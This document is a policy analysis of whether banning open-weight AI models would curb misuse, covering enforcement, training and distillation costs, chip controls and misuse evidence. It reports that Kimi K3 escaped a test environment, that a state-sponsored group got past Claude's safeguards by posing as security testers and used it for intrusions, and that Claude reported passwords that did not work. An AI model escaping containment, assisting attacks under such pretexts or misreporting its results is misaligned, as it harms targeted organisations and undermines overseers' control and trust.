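The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files. MacCarthy (2026) quotes this argument to rebut it in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that a government could shut off commercial use even if it could not stop downloads.

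Peng's claim about speed is roughly right for small models, and even the largest take only hours to download over a fast connection. A government that ordered a takedown only after publication would almost always be too late to stop the first copies.

A ban might hinder bad actors as well as the law-abiding. MacCarthy compares Peng's argument that it would stop only the law-abiding to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and points out that governments also forbid copyright infringement and child sexual abuse imagery despite imperfect enforcement. MacCarthy argues that bad actors would have to get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies that provide these services.

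Experience with pirated films supports part of this. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users after courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites or evaded the block. After providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, former users of those sites increased their visits to paid legal services by about 12%. Blocking many sites at once made piracy inconvenient enough for some people to give up. Bans on models may likewise do little unless many sites adopt them, since users moved thousands of image models from Civitai to Hugging Face when only Civitai banned them.

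The comparison works best for people who have a legal alternative. A student who can't download a banned chatbot can use a hosted one. Someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate has no legal alternative, and so has more reason to keep looking, although many would probably give up if the search took more than a few minutes.

A government can clear a banned model from hosts in its own country much more easily than it can make the model hard to find, as work against child sexual abuse imagery shows. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, says that Britain hosted 18% of the known material online in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. British companies removed the material quickly once the charity reported it. But offenders could use hosts in other countries, and the amount the charity finds worldwide has since reached record levels.

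MacCarthy's point about rented servers covers two services. Some cloud companies offer popular open-weight models ready to use, and a government could easily order them to remove a model from the list. They also rent out servers on which customers run their own software. To enforce a ban there, a company would have to inspect what its customers run and recognise a banned model even after someone had renamed or fine-tuned it. Criminals can also rent from hosts that ignore complaints, or run smaller models without renting a server.

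#### Organised criminals and states

MacCarthy also argues that outlawing a dangerous model would drive it underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary people as other goods sold on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' locations. This seems plausible for most opportunists, but illegal sites can attract many people with a strong motive. Playpen, a dark-web site for child sexual abuse imagery, had more than 150,000 users before the FBI seized it in 2015. The FBI then ran the site for about two weeks to identify visitors, which led to hundreds of arrests.

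For organised criminals, a closer comparison is Cobalt Strike. Companies buy this program to test their own security, and criminals use pirated copies to control computers they have broken into. Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, obtained a court order against these copies in 2023, and police in several countries joined a wider operation in 2024. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. So takedowns can make a tool harder for professional criminals to use, though some attackers switched to similar programs.

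That success was possible because criminals connect Cobalt Strike to machines on the open internet, where investigators can scan for it. A language model can write fraudulent emails on a private computer, where such scans would not detect it. Investigators could more easily find criminals who sell access to such a model, because sellers have to advertise and take payments.

Peng's argument applies most strongly to states. An intelligence agency can download a model on the day of its release, store it and run it on its own computers, without Hugging Face or an American cloud company. Sanctions might make it harder for the agency to buy chips, but a ban on the weights would hardly affect it.

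#### Commercial use

Mollick's claim is the easiest to accept, because companies have auditors, customers and insurers, and most would stop using a banned model even if nobody checked their servers. Many also reach models through services that a government can regulate. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were all from Chinese developers. The Decoder reported that the Trump administration considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but dropped the idea for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley.

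Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July, however, that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological attacks, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic competes with the makers of these models, so Amodei was arguing against his company's commercial interest.

A commercial ban could do more to prevent accidents. MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to security researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A law-abiding company could unintentionally cause damage by deploying such a model. A ban would work here mainly because such companies would obey it.

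MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, and proposes working with China to deal with them. The two countries already cooperate against networks that share child sexual abuse imagery, and both have an interest in preventing biological attacks. MacCarthy would also make access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, to give China a reason to cooperate. Such an agreement could reduce the supply of dangerous new models, but before a model was released, the two governments would have to agree that it was too dangerous to publish.

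## Distilling or training a comparable model in secret

Someone who can't find or steal a copy of a banned model could try to make an equivalent one. A ban on publishing weights would not forbid making one and keeping it private. The obstacles are money, chips and expertise.

### The cost of a training run

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, can be written as

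C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Four of the six operations go into working out the corrections, because the program calculates both how each weight should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters per token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

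To turn operations into money, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $139 million. The table applies the same rates to other runs. The row for Kimi K3 is a guess that borrows the 36 trillion training tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen3.

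| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 320 |
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Kimi K3, guess) | 16 million | $31 million | 7,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 350 million | $690 million | 160,000 |

These rates are slightly optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that training uses 15 to 35% of a chip's top speed and that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. With those ranges, the 10²⁶ run costs between $120 million and $560 million. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100, so only about 14,000 of them could finish the run in 90 days, though each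 costs more to rent.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued, the largest run of summer 2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would have cost about $3.5 billion at the rates above. Leading developers rarely disclose such figures, so outsiders can't confirm this.

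### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data preparation and models they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock market filings cover slightly later periods. At those shares, a company whose final runs cost $139 million would spend a total of between $600 million and $1.4 billion on research computing.

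A developer who copies known methods can skip some experiments. But Z.ai and MiniMax were following American companies and still used most of their research computing for other work.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations. The model has to write long answers before the training program can score them, and the chips work less efficiently while the model is writing.

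Staff cost less than chips but may be harder to get. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts a junior DeepSeek researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost about $15 million a year. Few people have managed a large training run, and most of them already work for well-known companies.

### Falling costs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today, an equally good one takes

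C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. At that rate a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP now will cost 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, and the rental bill will fall from $139 million to $1.4 million even if chips get no cheaper. The plausible range runs from under three years to nearly eight.

Small developers may benefit less from this gain. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements separately and found that most of the gain came from a few that help large models much more than small ones. The trend is also for text prediction in general, and the cost of training a model with a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

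Knowing that something is possible also saves work. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, the team's program scored 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took an estimated half as much computation. In language models, DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

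A publication ban only keeps a capability from those who can't afford to build it, so the ban weakens as costs fall. A few dozen organisations might be able to pay for a program that costs several hundred million dollars, but thousands could pay for one that costs a few million, and some of them would be in countries without a ban. A government could respond by lowering its compute threshold, but each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the law.

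### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs usually take place in one data centre, or in several joined by fast private lines, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for longer and then send compressed updates over the ordinary internet.

Runs of this kind are still small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took

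6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Both projects recruited participants openly, so they are poor evidence that anyone could do the same in secret. But they do suggest that rules aimed only at very large buildings will cover less of the world's training as the methods improve.

### How distillation shortens the path

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, one model, the student, learns from the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces

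−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single correct answer, including which wrong answers were nearly right.

Customers of a hosted model usually receive only text, so they collect its answers and train the student model to predict them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this looser practice as training on synthetic data. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model.

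The training itself is cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through them takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about $1,100 of rented time. Epoch AI compared the results on competition mathematics (AIME), easier mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

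| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

But the $1,100 covers only the last step. Alibaba had already trained these Qwen models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $4.8 million. A distiller needs a good model to start from, and most people can get one only because somebody published it. If a ban stopped new releases, distillers who couldn't afford to train a model would have to start from ageing ones.

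Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computation a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for a single narrow skill, which may be all that a criminal wants. However, the teacher model has to demonstrate the skill, and the safeguards on hosted models are meant to block dangerous demonstrations. An open-weight teacher with its safeguards removed can provide those demonstrations, and the distiller can also see its full output probabilities. A ban on new open-weight models would therefore hinder distillers somewhat, because the only teachers at the frontier would be models with safeguards.

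### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Epoch AI estimates that, at 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

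The US government also made this accusation in July, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

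China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July accusation. Its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, calls the charge baseless and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. The short gap is a reasonable argument that Chinese developers did not copy the very latest model, though they could still have learned from the one before. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu that month defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

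People disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but not level with them.

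Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks the effect of distillation is smaller and shrinking. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that developers mainly use a teacher model's answers early in the later stages of training, to get the student model started in a new subject. These datasets contain around a million questions. The developer then has to produce and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it once did. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3.

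Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. This opinion does not serve OpenAI's interest, since the company sells models that others distill. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely about six.

Anthropic's figures are evidence of how hard the companies tried, but they don't measure how much the companies' models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the Chinese developers could do for their own models. Amodei and Lambert may also disagree less than it seems, since even a modest saving could gain a developer a few months. Stricter control of access to hosted models would slow Chinese developers noticeably if Amodei is right, but only slightly if Lambert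 is. In either case, an American ban on publishing weights would not stop them from questioning Claude.

### Chip controls

A developer needs chips to train a model whether or not it publishes the weights. Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A ban on publishing weights would not affect such a model, but a shortage of chips could delay it.

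Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the details several times. China makes its own chips, but far fewer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. It projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

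Distillation offsets part of this disadvantage. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so chip controls limit both distillation and training. That is true for developers who want a frontier model, but the R1 example would take less than three days on a single machine with eight chips.

### Cloud rentals

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several such deals, all of them legal in May 2026. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. If each performs 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can complete a run of

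15,000 × (9 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

in 90 days. A smaller company, INF Tech, rented about 2,300 chips of the same generation through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan cites the argument that this is orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. But at the same speed they could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in under three weeks, so such a contract is large enough to produce a useful model.

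The Commerce Department restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

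To comply with a rule based on nationality, cloud providers must know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the government can't tell how Chinese companies use the chips they rent. The checks do little about customers from other countries, because the rule doesn't consider what a customer is training. A broader system could require identification from customers of any nationality who rent more than a certain amount of computing power.

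Tan also gives arguments against cloud controls. The controls might push data centres in South-East Asia towards Chinese chips and provoke China to restrict rare earth exports again. American intelligence agencies could also lose sight of Chinese developers' work, since the law lets them collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. And the export bureau already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips.

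### Watching large data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits. One in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips. At that ratio, the 32,000 chips in the 10²⁶ example need about 50 megawatts, as much as a small town. The 320 chips in the 10²⁴ example need half a megawatt, which a large office building might use.

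Satellite images can't show whether the computers in a building are training a model or answering customers' questions, so monitoring also requires inspections or reports from operators. Monitoring would have to extend well beyond the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI laboratories and Meta's together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a cluster of a given size makes up a shrinking share of what inspectors would have to watch.

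### What chip smuggling shows

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

The institute combined two estimates. For the first, it added up indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. It then discounted doubtful claims and scaled up the total, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The results were about 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to support each other, though both rest on guesses.

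The largest cases involve companies that could buy chips legally. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports an indictment unsealed in December over servers that allegedly went to China. On a smaller scale, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

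If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents work, China could use them for about twenty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Chip controls have therefore failed to keep China below the threshold American legislators use to define a frontier model. They have probably still limited China's total computing power, since legal buyers elsewhere obtained many times more. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which a government can afford more easily than a start-up can.

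Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that export controls can gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI. Still, delaying the largest training runs by a year or two would be more valuable than the delay from banning a model that foreign developers will match within weeks.

### Who could make a replacement

**Individuals** can't afford to train their own frontier model. At the rates above, $10,000 buys about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. They can distill a particular skill into a published model, but what they can achieve depends on which models are available. If many countries enforced a ban, individuals would gradually fall behind the frontier, while chip controls would hardly affect them.

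**Criminal groups** sometimes have enough money to train a modest model. The US Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run, including the usual experiments, might cost $6 million to $14 million, but the group would also have to recruit specialists and keep them quiet for months. It would be much easier to adapt an existing model, as the maker of the criminal chatbot WormGPT reportedly did in 2023 with the open-weight GPT-J. Customer checks at cloud companies could deter the few groups that might try to train their own model, though a run of this size would not stand out among those of legitimate customers.

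Companies can build strong models if they have a few hundred million dollars. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, and MiniMax spent $141 million. Most companies would not need to work in secret, because a ban on publishing weights would still let them train models for their own use or sell access to them. Chip and cloud controls would slow Chinese companies in particular. A company elsewhere that wanted to hide a dangerous project would have to keep its staff, investors and suppliers from talking.

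**States** differ widely in their ability to train a comparable model. The United States and China can train frontier models without using published weights, and chip controls can only limit the number and size of the models China trains. Smaller states may have the money but lack the chips and engineers. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, which on paper would pay for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and the experiments around it, but the country would struggle to find 32,000 advanced chips and the engineers to run them. Published weights are by far the cheapest source of a strong model for such a state, so if all the leading countries banned publishing them, the ban would set it back more than it would China.

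## Evidence on how much open release adds to misuse

Reports of misuse rarely show a model's marginal risk, because they seldom include what else the offender could have used. They also cover hosted models much better than open-weight ones, because providers of hosted models can search their customers' requests and publish what they find, while nobody can do this for models run on private machines. The known cases therefore understate the misuse of open-weight models by an unknown amount.

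### Sexual and fraudulent imagery

The link between published weights and harm is clearest for sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged 2,978 criminal under British law. The charity noted that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, undetected. According to the Associated Press, these offenders favoured Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, while OpenAI had largely blocked such use of its hosted generator, DALL-E.

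The foundation then found AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse as well, 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It said in mid-2025 that offenders appeared to have fine-tuned a freely available video model on real abuse footage. The figures count only the videos its analysts came across, but a change in where they looked could hardly explain such a large rise.

The marginal risk was large when the first capable open image models came out, as it was for the sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues studied. Without those models, most of these offenders would have had to edit photographs by hand or get around the safeguards on a hosted model, whose provider could report them. Newer releases add less risk, though a better video model may do things the old ones couldn't.

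Hosted models can cause the same harm if their providers permit it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January.

Some hosted services also depend on open weights. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of fake nude pictures together drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. It attributed the growth of this business mainly to open image models. The visitors never handled any weights, but the operators would have struggled to build such services on a hosted model that prohibited nudity.

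The evidence on fraud and deception points less clearly to open release. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording used ElevenLabs, a hosted service, and said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Around the same time, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked colleagues, but nobody has publicly identified the software used. As long as hosted services can clone voices this cheaply, a ban on publishing weights would do little to hinder fraudsters.

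### Cyberattacks

In the best-documented AI-assisted attacks, the attackers used hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group got around the safeguards by pretending to be security testers. It broke into only a few of the targets, mostly with hacking programs that anyone can download. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. The group could probably have done the same without AI, given more staff and time. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

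Known attacks with open-weight models are more modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found a malicious program, LameHug, in emails sent to officials. The program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching the infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. A programmer could have written these commands in advance. LameHug also reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

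Criminals who sell chatbots use both hosted and open-weight models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and concluded that one passed requests to xAI's hosted Grok and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out in June 2026, though still well below the strongest closed American models. A month later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 by having it attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports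 that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one of its ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Attackers could already use GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the same attack. The testers also asked both models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Kimi K3 scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. Kimi K3 is a moderate improvement for an attacker who already had GLM-5.2. The strongest hosted models would have been far more useful, but the testers ran them without the filters that ordinary customers face.

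### Biological weapons

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its hosted models how to make dangerous pathogens. It also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. Biological attacks are too rare for case reports to show what AI adds, so researchers have turned to experiments.

#### The novice trial

The largest laboratory experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

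Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Yet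 both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps.

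The trial used only hosted models, but with the filters off they offered roughly what an equally capable open-weight model would. Open-weight models this capable now exist. On Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial, scores 150. The index does not measure biology separately, so these scores are only a rough guide to how much help with biology people can now get from downloadable models.

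#### Evidence on later models

Newer models would probably help novices more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and models from 2026 were more accurate. Some failures in the trial therefore came from the AI's mistakes as well as the participants' inexperience. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

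AI helped novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems in 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

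Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the hosted models' safeguards. So an open-weight model would have given a novice little more than a hosted one did at that time. As filters on hosted models improve, an equally capable open-weight model adds more risk.

According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's test results, nobody wrote a complete virology protocol even with Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. People using it made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic nevertheless treats the later Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons. It considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than its Fable 5 model, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka uses. This ranking does not show that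 Kimi K3.1 Pro can give the same help with weapons, but it is a good reason to test whether it can.

Experiments with novices also do not measure how much AI helps people who already have training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can now run some specialised biological design programs on their own. This lets more people use the programs and experts test far more designs.

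Improved laboratory skill does not translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate is about half that benefit.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

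The capability lag is the time between an ability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. To calculate it for a date t, researchers take the best open-weight score on that date and find the first date, T, on which a closed model scored at least as high. The lag is then

t − T.

The measured lag of open-weight models is shorter just after a release than just before the next one. Raschka found that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

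In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied a similar method to hacking, comparing models' success rates on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. From these two comparisons, the institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

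A newer measurement of hacking ability falls at the upper end of that range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Mozilla measured the lag through the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is therefore

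5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

Forecasts of when open models' lag behind closed models will disappear are unreliable. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months on a related index.

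| Source | Ability measured | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | July | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | July | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, several benchmarks | October | 6–7 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | June | Just under 5 months |
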